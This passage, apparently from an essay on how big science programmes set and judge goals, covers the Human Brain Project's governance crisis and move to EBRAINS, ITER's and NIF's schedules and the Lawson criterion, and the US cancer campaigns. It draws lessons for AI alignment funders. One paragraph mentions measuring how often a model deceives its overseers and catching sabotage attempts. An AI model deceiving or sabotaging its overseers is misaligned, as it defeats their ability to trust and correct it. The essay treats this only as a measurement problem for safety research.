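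The signatories also promised not to apply for "partnering projects", which gave them leverage. The Commission had guaranteed only about half of the €1 billion. Researchers across Europe were supposed to raise the rest from national funders and bring it, with their data, into the project. A boycott by the best laboratories could therefore deprive the project of both money and data.

In *Row hits flagship brain plan*, Markram told Nature that the criticisms were a minority view among participants. He called the complaints about transparency "entirely groundless" but agreed to follow recommendations from the project's own advisory boards.

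Accounts differ on who started the mediation that followed. Theil credits Markram, while other reporters credit the Commission. In slides for its funders, the project said that its board of directors decided on mediation in October 2014 (Human Brain Project, 2015). The board chose Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany as mediator, and he led a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project.

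On 26 February 2015, before the committee published its findings, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, as reported in Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). In March, with the findings still unpublished, the Commission released a review by its own secret panel. The project's slides describe it as a "positive review" of a project that had met many of its goals, but Science|Business covered it under the headline *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*.

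### What the mediators found

The 53-page mediation report came out on 19 March 2015. All but two members of the committee agreed with the critics on almost every point. According to the findings Theil quotes, Markram and two other scientists controlled the board, which divided the money among 112 institutions, and projects belonging to Markram and several other board members benefited from its decisions. (Scientists in the American cancer virus programme had similarly awarded contracts to themselves.) The committee also found that Markram sat on all the advisory boards and reported to them.

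The mediators wrote that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost credibility as a result. They asked its leaders to choose a few concrete objectives that they could reach in time, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and open part of the budget to outside competition. They also wanted the leaders to replace the single grand simulation with smaller, better-defined ones, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

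The committee was not neutral. Dayan was a member and had signed the open letter, while Marquardt's research centre was a partner in the project. But a mediation needs people from both sides, and anyone could check the most damaging findings, which were about who sat on which board and who received money. The judgement that expectations were unrealistic depended more on opinion, but it has held up well.

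The project conceded most of this. It replaced the executive committee with a board of 22, restored cognitive neuroscience and made every group, including Markram's, reapply for funding every two years. Mainen still thought the reforms might not go far enough. Theil doubted that any of them would have happened without the revolt, since the Commission began mentioning governance problems only after the open letter. Unlike ICOT's evaluators, the neuroscientists could refuse to take part, and they were happy to see the money go elsewhere.

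### From a simulated brain to a data platform

Over the following years the project moved towards EBRAINS, an online platform that gives researchers access to brain atlases, data, simulation software and supercomputers. The table lists the aims in order. The entry for 2013 comes from the grant's record in CORDIS, the EU's research database. Those for 2018 and 2020 come from Forschungszentrum Jülich's *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018) and *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020). The 2022 entry comes from CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. In the last entry, Pipa and colleagues describe the objective in hindsight.

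| Year | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Simulate the whole human brain within ten years |
| 2013 | Build six computing platforms and "ultimately" emulate the brain's computational capabilities |
| 2014 | Continue with the platforms and drop cognitive neuroscience |
| 2015 | Restore cognitive neuroscience and build data tools that are not only for simulation |
| 2018 | Build a research infrastructure for neuroscience |
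| 2020 | Study three areas of brain science and connect EBRAINS with European research |
| 2022 | Establish EBRAINS, the first of seven objectives |
| 2024 | Develop a digital infrastructure for collecting, sharing and modelling data about the brain |

In November 2019, the Human Brain Project spun out the organisation that runs EBRAINS as a Belgian non-profit, which later replaced EPFL as coordinator of the whole project, according to Research Professional News' *EU’s €1 billion neuroscience initiative eyes future with leadership shift*.

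This looks like a clear case of goal substitution, but the project's defenders have a point. The six platforms were in the contract from the beginning, so the contract alone shows more continuity than change. On its closing web page, the Human Brain Project quoted its 2012 summary, which promised a "technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research, and said it had delivered this.

The project became famous for Markram's promise to the public and politicians that he would simulate a human brain, but the contract committed his consortium mainly to software and computing services. When the simulation proved out of reach, the consortium could defend itself by pointing to the contract. The Commission could have prevented this at the start by writing the promise into the contract or asking Markram to withdraw it.

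Changing course was probably right, since the mediators had asked for more achievable aims and even the critics valued the work on data and software. The problem was how people judged the result. Pipa and colleagues describe the infrastructure as the project's specific objective and conclude that the project achieved it. They barely discuss why Markram's simulation did not happen, although most people knew the project for that simulation. Alignment funders could face a similar problem if they pay for an explanation of how a model reasons and receive popular software tools instead. The tools may be worth the money, but the funders still need to record that they did not get the explanation.

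### What the ten-year assessment counted

The Commission published the assessment in September 2024. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls the assessment's conclusion "strongly positive", which is fair. Pipa and colleagues credit the project with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience. They report that it exceeded its targets on nine of its 15 performance indicators but not on the other six, and that it did particularly well on the numbers of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed data and models to it.

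EBRAINS took shape late in the project, so the targets for its use probably date from the later years, when the project's managers had a better idea of what they could achieve. The user counts are also uncertain. By September 2023 EBRAINS had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions. The executive summary calls them "returning users", but the assessors warn later in the same document that the figures may be biased because they do not separate out people who logged in only once. The brain atlas, one of the platform's best-known products, had about 1,500 users a month in 2024.

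Even a perfect count would show only that researchers found the platform useful, perhaps because it offered free computing time, not that they understood the brain any better. The project's 3,000 publications and 70,000 LinkedIn followers don't show that either. Citations and downloads of an alignment tool are proxies with the same weakness.

The assessors were not entirely independent. All five had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the people they interviewed included its scientific director, Katrin Amunts. Like ICOT's evaluators, they still identified faults. In the chapters on each field, they write that hospitals made little use of a platform for sharing clinical data, that the work on brain-inspired AI was "quite fragmented", and that the project never developed a strategy for its robotics research. They left these criticisms out of the executive summary, the part most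 officials will read.

Yves Frégnac, who had stayed in the project after criticising it in 2014, gave a similar but blunter description. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Nature in 2023. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough after ten years and had not seen one. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, thought the project had lacked a list of reasonable questions to address. Even Viktor Jirsa, a member of the project's board, agreed that its robotics research still had "zero link" to its clinical work.

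Many of the project's individual outputs are good. The atlas maps about 200 brain regions, including six previously unidentified ones in the prefrontal cortex. Project members also helped to develop computer chips modelled on neurons and an implant that stimulates the spinal cord so that paralysed patients can walk. It is harder to say how much of this the project caused. Human Brain Project (2017) listed Blue Brain and both of the project's brain-inspired chip designs, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, among the earlier and existing programmes that the project built on.

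The work on epilepsy comes closest to a real test. Jirsa's team combines scans of a patient's brain with a mathematical model to estimate where the seizures start. EPINOV, a clinical trial with 356 patients in France, is testing whether this improves the success rate of surgery. That success rate is a far better indicator than the number of users, because it depends on whether patients still have seizures. The results were still pending when the assessors finished writing in July 2024. The method owes little to Markram's original plan, since its software models the average activity of large populations of neurons rather than individual cells. The assessors call this kind of personalised modelling "unforeseen", and it might not have survived if the project had kept strictly to its original goal.

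Sources disagree about what the project cost the EU. Nature reported that the project received €607 million in all, including €406 million from the EU. Pipa and colleagues call the entire €607 million EU funding, while the World Federation of Neurology's *Among the project's highlight achievements are a three-dimensional, digital atlas* (2023) gives it as the total budget. Nature's figure for the EU's share is more likely to be right, because it is close to the roughly €430 million that Frégnac and Laurent gave in 2014 as the Commission's planned share. If so, other funders supplied about €200 million, less than half of what the plan required from them.

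### How the American BRAIN Initiative chose its goals

President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, three months after the Human Brain Project won its competition. American neuroscientists similarly feared that the initiative would take money from other research to pursue vague and perhaps impossible goals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded by putting it on hold. Fifteen leading brain researchers spent a year holding public workshops and working out what the programme should do. They settled on new tools for recording, measuring and stimulating brain activity.

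The NIH then invited teams to compete for grants, and independent scientists reviewed the applications. No single group controlled the budget, and if one model of the brain failed, the rest of the work could still be useful. The program was also large. In 2014 the NIH asked Congress for $4.5 billion over 12 years, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). The NIH's approach resembles what McCarthy had recommended in response to the Fifth Generation project.

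The comparison is slightly too favourable to the American initiative. Theil praised it in 2015, when it was too early to judge its success, and its promise to develop tools was easier to keep than a promise to simulate a brain. Peer review also tends to favour ideas that reviewers already accept, which is a serious drawback in a pre-paradigmatic field. John Ngai, the initiative's director, has defended the Human Brain Project's emphasis on collecting data and considers EBRAINS a valuable tool. The American programme does show that a funder can stop for a year to settle its goals without losing political support.

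The Graphene Flagship, which studies a form of carbon one atom thick, is in some ways a closer comparison. The same jury chose it in the same competition, for the same industrial reasons and with the same budget, and it caused little controversy. All its subproject leaders sat on the executive board, and its task was to find uses for a material that already existed. An anonymous jury and a political motive were therefore not enough to make a project fail. The Human Brain Project also had a goal that nobody knew how to reach and leaders who controlled their own funding.

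### EBRAINS and Blue Brain since 2023

EBRAINS nearly ran out of EU money. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it going, then reopened the call in June after negotiations. The second application succeeded, and a new project, EBRAINS 2.0, began in January 2024 with €38 million to last until 2026. Pipa and colleagues present this grant as a result of the Human Brain Project's success and do not mention the earlier rejection. They report that EBRAINS now has more than 10,000 users, but they want it to become easier to use and to show private investors what it is worth.

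The new project's governance plan, which EBRAINS (2026) posted in April, reflects a lesson from 2014. One section sets out procedures for identifying and managing members' links and conflicts of interest.

Markram remained director of Blue Brain, the project that gave rise to the Human Brain Project, until it closed at the end of 2024. He said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that it had spent 330 million Swiss francs from the Swiss government. According to EPFL's *Blue Brain Project*, the team completed its mission by developing the main algorithms for building faithful digital copies of a brain. EPFL's *Press Resources* reports that the team modelled 70 million neurons, roughly the number in a mouse's brain and less than a thousandth of the number in a human one. Markram now describes the task as finding "the recipe to build the brain". He has helped to set up the Open Brain Institute,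 a foundation that is making the recipe available for free.

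## Fusion power: ITER and the National Ignition Facility

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Physicists have been trying to turn that energy into electricity since the early 1950s. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice means heating the fuel to about 100 million °C or more. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. The hard part is keeping the plasma hot and dense long enough. ITER, an international machine under construction in southern France, will hold its plasma in place with magnets. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a fuel capsule so quickly that the fuel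 burns before it can fly apart.

Both projects missed their target dates by many years. But fusion researchers, unlike those at ICOT and the Human Brain Project, have since 1955 had a measure of progress that follows from the physics of their goal.

### The Lawson criterion

Physicists judge a fusion experiment by its *energy gain*, the fusion energy it releases divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel. A gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven. In magnetic fusion, *ignition* means that the reactions alone keep the plasma hot. In 1955 John Lawson, at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, calculated what a plasma needs for a useful gain. His own threshold was a gain of 2 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*), but "the Lawson criterion" now usually refers to ignition.

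The calculation compares the heat that a plasma makes with the heat it loses. About a fifth of the energy from each reaction goes to the helium nucleus, which is electrically charged, so magnets can keep it in the plasma. The neutron escapes with the rest. For each cubic metre of plasma:

```
heating = (n/2) × (n/2) × R × E
losses  = 3 × n × T / τ
```

Here *n* is the number of nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. *R* measures how readily they react at temperature *T*, and *E* is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma stores an amount of heat equal to 3*nT*. The confinement time, *τ*, measures how slowly that heat leaks away. At ignition the heating equals the losses. Setting them equal and multiplying by *T* gives:

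```
n × T × τ = 12 × T² / (R × E)
```

The left side is the *triple product* of density, temperature and confinement time. Fusion researchers measure temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. At 15 keV, *R* is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second and *E* is 3,500 keV, so the plasma needs a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. The requirement is close to its minimum at this temperature and rises at both lower and higher ones. A real machine needs somewhat more, because its plasma also loses energy as radiation and contains impurities.

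On 17 February 1995, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached a density of 6.6 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 43 keV and a confinement time of 0.28 seconds:

```
6.6 × 10¹⁹ × 43 × 0.28 = 7.9 × 10²⁰ keV s/m³
```

This is about a quarter of the minimum for ignition, but the comparison overstates how close TFTR came. At 43 keV, ignition requires between 7 and 8 × 10²¹, and TFTR reached only about a tenth of that. The requirement is higher because a hotter plasma has more heat to lose, and above a certain temperature the nuclei hardly react any more readily. Wurzel and Hsu therefore warn that researchers can trade density against confinement time but can't trade either against temperature.

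TFTR's 1995 result is still the highest triple product of any tokamak, the type of doughnut-shaped magnetic machine that includes ITER. In that run, TFTR produced only 2.8 megawatts of fusion power from 17 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.16. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET) in England produced 16 megawatts from 26, a gain of 0.63, with a triple product about 40% lower. So even an indicator taken directly from the physics can rank two machines in the wrong order.

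### A steep rise, then a plateau

In 1969 the Soviet T-3 tokamak had a triple product of 2 × 10¹⁶, about 150,000 times too low for ignition. Laboratories around the world then switched to tokamaks. Princeton's PLT reached 3.2 × 10¹⁸ in 1976, and two compact machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached 2.4 × 10¹⁹ in 1978 and 1.2 × 10²⁰ in 1984. JET reached 6.1 × 10²⁰ in 1991, and TFTR set its record in 1995. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, the record rose nearly 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling about every 20 months.

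That line then went flat. If it had kept rising at the rate seen by 1995, a tokamak would have reached the minimum for ignition before the end of the century. Each big jump had needed a new machine, usually a larger one, and nobody built the successor to TFTR and JET. JET's last two campaigns with tritium, in 2021 and 2023, had triple products of only 2.2 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²⁰.

By then, JET's operators wanted long, steady runs to help them prepare for ITER, rather than a record triple product. In 2023 they released 69 million joules of fusion energy in a single run, more than any machine before. The triple product fell, but the experiments became more relevant to a power station. Wurzel and Hsu expect the next big rise to come from SPARC, a private American tokamak projected for 2027, and from ITER, which should reach 7.4 × 10²¹ in 2039.

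### The 1976 plan and its price list

In July 1976, at the height of public concern about energy supplies, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan set out how to build a demonstration reactor, a prototype that would lead directly to commercial power stations. ERDA described five levels of funding, which it called Logics, and estimated what each would deliver and when. The table gives the plan's figures, with costs in 1978 dollars, counted from 1978 until the reactor starts.

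| Logic | Approach | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | No figure |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for funds | Early 21st century | $16.2bn |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5bn |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8bn |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1bn |

Up to Logic IV, going faster made the whole programme slightly cheaper, because a slower programme has running costs for longer. Only the fastest option cost more.

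The planners also made the date depend on results. Under Logic III, they expected the tokamak reactor in 1995 if the research went well and in 2005 if it went badly. They scheduled a review of tokamaks for 1979 and reviews of rival designs for 1982 and 1985. The reviewers would rate the physics and the engineering separately as good, fair or poor, and the ratings would determine which machine to build next, or whether to wait. On paper these were better stage gates than ICOT's, because ERDA had worked out in advance how it would respond to a bad result.

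Congress then turned the estimate into a promise with the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Its sponsors wrote into the law that progress was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". The Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). Congress also stated in the Act that funding would have to double within seven years, but left the money to later budgets.

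### The case that fusion was underfunded

The programme never received the planned funding. Stephen Dean, who chaired ERDA's planning group, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that President Carter signed the Act just as the energy crisis was ending and that nobody carried it out. The Department of Energy (1985) acknowledged that the year-2000 goal had guided the programme until a few years earlier, and explained that there was now less urgency. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion, compared with the 1976 estimate of about $36 billion for the whole programme, from its beginning to a working demonstration reactor (both in 1990 dollars).

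The deepest cuts came later. Congress gave the programme 40% less for 1996 than the department had asked for, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). TFTR closed in 1997, and in 1998 Congress told the department to leave the ITER project, which was still at the design stage.

Congress also told the department to concentrate on plasma science, and officials moved fusion from the energy budget to the science budget. In 1999 Michael Holland, who examined the fusion budget at the White House, told researchers that he would judge them by scientific excellence, as he did particle physicists. Two years later a National Research Council committee rated their work as highly as that in other leading areas of physics. This goal substitution was open, because Congress ordered it and the programme's leaders dropped the target date instead of claiming to have met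 it.

Dean blames the budget for the delay. He writes that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built a compact tokamak proposed for the early 1990s. He has an obvious interest in defending his own plan, but ERDA did tie the 1998 date to a level of funding that Congress did not provide, so the missed date is weak evidence that the planners were wrong.

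Even with the money, a reactor might not have been ready on time. ERDA's planners allowed six years, from 1979 to 1985, to build a machine that might reach ignition, and another six to build an experimental power reactor. They had no experience of building either. TFTR was funded, but it still started up about 18 months later than the plan had assumed. ITER is a harder test of the defence because it comes closest to being a machine on the scale of those two later steps whose funders kept paying.

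### ITER's five starting dates

ITER grew out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 2006 the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which had left the project and rejoined, agreed to build it. The EU pays nearly half and the others share the rest equally. ITER's designers want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, although the machine will not generate electricity.

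The table's dates for 2006 and 2014 come from Science (2014), and those from before July 2010 come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) gives the 2016 schedule, and slides by Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, give the latest one.

| Schedule as of | First plasma or start of research | Start of deuterium-tritium operation |
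|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| Before July 2010 | 2018 | 2026 |
| Early 2014 | 2020 | – |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

In both 2006 and 2024, ITER was scheduled to start up in ten years. The comparison is slightly unfair because the milestone changed. Under the 2016 schedule, the "first plasma" of 2025 would have been a brief test in an incomplete machine, which was good for publicity but would have shown little about fusion. The managers now plan to install more components first instead, then go straight into 27 months of research.

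ITER's cost is harder to establish because members supply most of the parts themselves and do not all publish what they spend. *Science* reported in 2014 that the estimate had tripled since 2006 to at least €16 billion. ITER's managers announced increases of roughly €4 billion with the 2016 schedule and €5 billion with the next. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that the estimate for Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*).

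### The 2013 management assessment

The ITER agreement requires an outside assessment of the management every two years. The first two were critical, and the third, in 2013, was much harsher. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led a team that warned that the "project is in a malaise and could drift out of control." *Turmoil at ITER continues*, in Physics Today, reports that this became public because someone leaked the summary to the New Yorker. Madia's team found an academic culture in which staff debated at length and decided slowly. Its 11 recommendations included replacing the director-general, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers. According to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion, the assessors also asked for a realistic schedule.

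In February 2014, ITER's governing council approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER 2014). As at the Human Brain Project, outside pressure probably helped, since some members of the US Congress wanted the country to withdraw from ITER. The US Government Accountability Office complained that the Department of Energy could not even finalize its own cost estimate, because the estimate depended on an international schedule that the auditors considered unreliable.

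A new director-general, Bernard Bigot, took over in 2015 and produced the 2016 schedule, which also failed. Becoulet attributes the failure to late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". In 2022, for instance, engineers found cracks in cooling pipes and faulty edges on sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. They had to lift out a section they had already installed. The assessors had correctly diagnosed the problem in 2013, but the next schedule was still unrealistic.

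The 2024 schedule has gone better so far. The council endorsed its overall approach in November 2024, according to ITER (2024), and was still praising progress under it in June 2026, according to ITER (2026). The managers publish a Schedule Performance Index, which divides the value of the work done by the value of the work planned up to that date. ITER (2025) reported that the index was above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, meaning the project was slightly ahead of schedule.

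That index is a weak proxy because the managers measure it against their latest schedule. A project that slips by nine years and then adopts a new plan starts again at 1.0. Progress in assembling the machine is better evidence. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the vacuum vessel's nine sections almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 they lowered the seventh between two others, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. The last two should follow in the first half of 2027, about seven years before research is due to start.

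ITER undermines the strong version of the underfunding defence, because its members kept paying when costs rose and the machine still fell 18 years behind. Becoulet's list does not include a shortage of money or anything about the density, temperature or confinement time of a plasma.

ITER isn't a clean test, though, because its funding was not perfectly steady. Congress withheld nearly all of the American contribution in 2008. ITER's seven members also insisted on each making parts of the machine, partly to give their own industries experience, and this caused delays that a national project might have avoided. JET, built under a single European management, was finished in about five years. Dean's argument is a sound explanation of why nobody built the next American machine in the 1980s, but it gives no good reason to believe the date of 1998.

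### How NIF missed its deadline

The National Ignition Facility, by contrast, missed its deadline and lost the confidence of many reviewers, but then reached its goal. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory finished building it in 2009 for about $3.5 billion. The government paid for it mainly to study nuclear weapons without test explosions, and fusion energy was a secondary reason.

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser, heating its walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule the size of a peppercorn, which drives the rest inwards. If the compression is even enough, a hot spot forms in the centre and starts to fuse. Helium nuclei from these reactions heat the surrounding fuel, which then burns as well.

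Livermore's physicists designed the first targets with computer simulations checked against experiments on smaller lasers and underground nuclear tests. The simulations predicted ignition, with more than 10 million joules of fusion energy from each shot. The National Ignition Campaign was supposed to achieve this by the end of September 2012, but its best shots released only a few thousand joules. The capsules compressed less evenly than in the simulations, and shell material mixed into the hot spot and cooled it.

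Stephen Bodner, who once led a rival laser programme at the Naval Research Laboratory, had argued since the 1990s that NIF would not ignite. In mid-2012, outside experts reviewing the campaign for the Department of Energy gave it almost no chance of meeting the deadline and noted that its simulations did not match the measurements. In 2016, another group of government reviewers questioned whether NIF could ever reach ignition in its existing form.

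The reviewers were right that nobody should trust the simulations. The physicists had used them to predict conditions that no laser had ever produced, so agreement with earlier experiments was weak evidence that the predictions were accurate. The doubts about ignition itself were wrong, although Bodner's seemed correct for ten years. A historian writing in 2021 might have concluded that everyone should have listened to him.

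### The measurements that showed progress

After 2012 the physicists relied more on measurements. In 2013 they changed the timing of the laser pulse, accepting less compression for a steadier implosion. Fusion output rose several-fold, and for the first time the reactions released more energy than the fuel had absorbed. Later teams switched to diamond capsules, made them smoother, changed the cylinders and raised the laser energy slightly. Wurzel and Hsu list the results, some of which appear below in thousands of joules.

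| Date | Fusion energy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 14 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 53 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 170 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1,300 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 3,100 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 5,200 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 8,600 | 4.1 |

A funder who watched only the gain would have seen it stay below 0.1 for more than seven years and then rise more than sevenfold in six months. Self-heating is a feedback process in which a hotter centre produces more fusion, which heats it further. Below the threshold each improvement adds a little energy, but near it a small improvement can multiply the output.

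The share of the heat that came from fusion was a better guide to how close NIF was to ignition. By early 2021 the helium nuclei were heating the fuel more than the compression was, even though the gain was still only 0.09. Physicists also had a calculated threshold, which Wurzel and Hsu describe as the point at which the helium nuclei have deposited 1.4 times the energy the hot spot contains at the moment of peak fusion. Reviewers could compare each shot with that threshold as well as with the previous shot, which ICOT's reviewers could not do.

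The triple product was less useful by then. It rose from 1.1 × 10²² in March 2014 to 1.7 × 10²² in August 2017, but was slightly lower in August 2021, although the output was about 25 times higher. An ignited capsule blows itself apart sooner, so its confinement time falls. Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting NIF's triple product after the 2021 shot. An indicator can track progress for decades and then stop doing so once a programme nears its goal.

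Livermore also had a definition of success that it could not easily change. In 1997 a National Academies committee defined ignition at NIF as producing more fusion energy than the laser put in. The August 2021 shot ignited by the physicists' own criterion but fell short of the committee's definition, and the first attempts to repeat it did much worse. On 5 December 2022 a laser pulse of about 2 million joules released 3.1 million joules of fusion energy, which met the committee's definition. By April 2025 eight shots had met it. Nobody had to argue about whether Livermore had relaxed its definition of success, as people still do about the Human Brain Project.

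NIF shows a risk of firm deadlines. A *stopping rule* is a condition, written down in advance, under which a programme ends. A rule that NIF must ignite by September 2012 or close would have ended a programme that later succeeded. NIF survived partly because the weapons laboratories needed it, a protection that few research programmes have. A rule based on self-heating could have worked better. It would have ended the effort if several years of changes to the targets brought the fuel no closer to the threshold. But physicists could write such a rule only because they knew where the threshold was.

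### What energy gain leaves out

NIF's gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. The laser draws roughly 300 million joules of electricity to produce about 2 million joules of light, so even the record shot returned less than 3% of the energy the facility used. Wurzel and Hsu call the ratio of fusion energy to electricity drawn wall-plug gain. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

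A power station must also be reliable and affordable. One based on lasers would have to ignite several capsules every second, while NIF's operators may take a day to prepare one high-energy shot. A magnetic plant would have to make its own tritium, survive years of neutron damage and let robots replace radioactive parts. ERDA's planners recognized these demands in 1976 and divided the work into 21 elements, only four of which were physics. The triple product covers part of the physics but none of the other 17 elements, which included materials, tritium, maintenance, plant availability and economics. Each element had to pass through four levels of testing, from early experiments to a full-scale prototype.

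Congress specified that the demonstration plant in the 1980 Act "need not be economically competitive". Even if the United States had built it on time, the plant would have shown that fusion could generate electricity but not whether anyone would want to buy it.

The triple product is still a far better indicator than ICOT's inferences per second, because a magnetically confined plasma with the right temperature and triple product will ignite in any machine, while no equation connects a computer's inference speed with how much it understands. But both indicators leave out how the technology compares with its competitors. ICOT's machines had to compete with ordinary workstations, and fusion plants will have to compete with solar panels and fission reactors.

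Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lawson's equation. They can measure how often a model deceives its overseers in a test, but nobody can calculate how low that rate must be for a more capable system to be safe. Even a measure with a proven threshold would cover only part of the problem. For example, a method that caught every attempt at sabotage might make the system too slow or expensive for any company to use.

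Investors are funding fusion before the remaining measurements are made. Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news. Governments have become more careful about dates. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission set out plans to have the rules, industry and finance for the EU's first commercial fusion plants in place by 2034. Feore notes that 2034 is not a target for generating electricity.

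## The war on cancer and the cancer moonshots

The American campaigns against cancer seemed to have a simpler measure of progress than fusion did, because their leaders wanted fewer people to die of cancer and the government already counted the deaths. But the leaders missed one target date after another, and argued with their critics for decades over which numbers showed progress.

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon. Congress responded with the National Cancer Act of 1971, which expanded the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that funds much of the country's cancer research. The table lists that campaign and the four that followed. Its death rates are age-adjusted, meaning they allow for the ageing of the population.

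| Set in | Goal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Conquer cancer, by 1976 in some supporters' hopes | $1.5bn authorised over three years | Death rate still rising in 1976 |
| Mid-1980s | Halve the death rate by 2000 | NCI's regular budget | Less than 9% below its 1991 peak |
| 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | NCI's regular budget | Nearly 600,000 deaths in 2015 |
| 2016 | Make ten years' progress in five | $1.8bn authorised over seven years | No agreed way to tell |
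| 2022 | Cut the death rate by at least half by 2047 | No dedicated research fund since 2023 | Rate falling at about half the necessary speed |

### Deadlines in 1976, 2000 and 2015

According to the National Cancer Institute, Congress authorised $400 million for the first year of the 1971 campaign, $500 million for the second and $600 million for the third. The Act had no deadline, but according to a history from the National Academies, some of its supporters expected scientists to solve the problem by the country's 200th birthday in 1976, since scientists had already built the atomic bomb and put a man on the Moon. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, objected that this was like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. McCarthy made much the same point about Apollo-style plans for computing 12 years later.

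In the mid-1980s NCI set a measurable goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000 and published a breakdown of how the reduction would be achieved. The Association of Community Cancer Centers' *The next fifteen years* reports that full use of existing treatments could cut the death rate by 10 to 15%, and treatments expected soon by another 10%. At least half of the reduction therefore had to come from other changes, mainly less smoking and more women attending screening, neither of which NCI controlled.

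The cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It then fell by less than 1% a year for the rest of the decade, as the statistician John Bailar wrote in *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

The next goal was far more ambitious. In February 2003 NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, told the institute's advisory board that he meant "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Sets A Goal*, 2003). He announced this unexpectedly, in the middle of his other remarks. When board members questioned him four months later, he denied that the expectation was unrealistic (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015*, 2003). In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the goal five years sooner. In *Director's Update* (2005), von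 Eschenbach called this an important question and set out to answer it.

Von Eschenbach based the date on what he called exponential growth in biomedical science. He used that growth as a proxy for progress towards the goal, but had no evidence of how the two were related. Knowledge of tumours can grow quickly without a comparable fall in cancer deaths. NCI's earlier plan was also too optimistic, but critics could at least check which of its parts were happening.

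### The search for a human cancer virus

NCI's most ambitious attempt to reach a cure by planning had started before the Act. In 1964 Congress gave NCI $10 million to look for viruses that cause leukaemia, and the search grew into the Special Virus Cancer Program. Viruses were known to cause cancer in chickens, mice and cats, so the programme's leaders thought they might cause most human cancer too. If so, NCI could identify the viruses and develop vaccines, as other scientists had recently done for polio. The programme's planners drew flow charts of the steps from finding a virus to preventing the disease.

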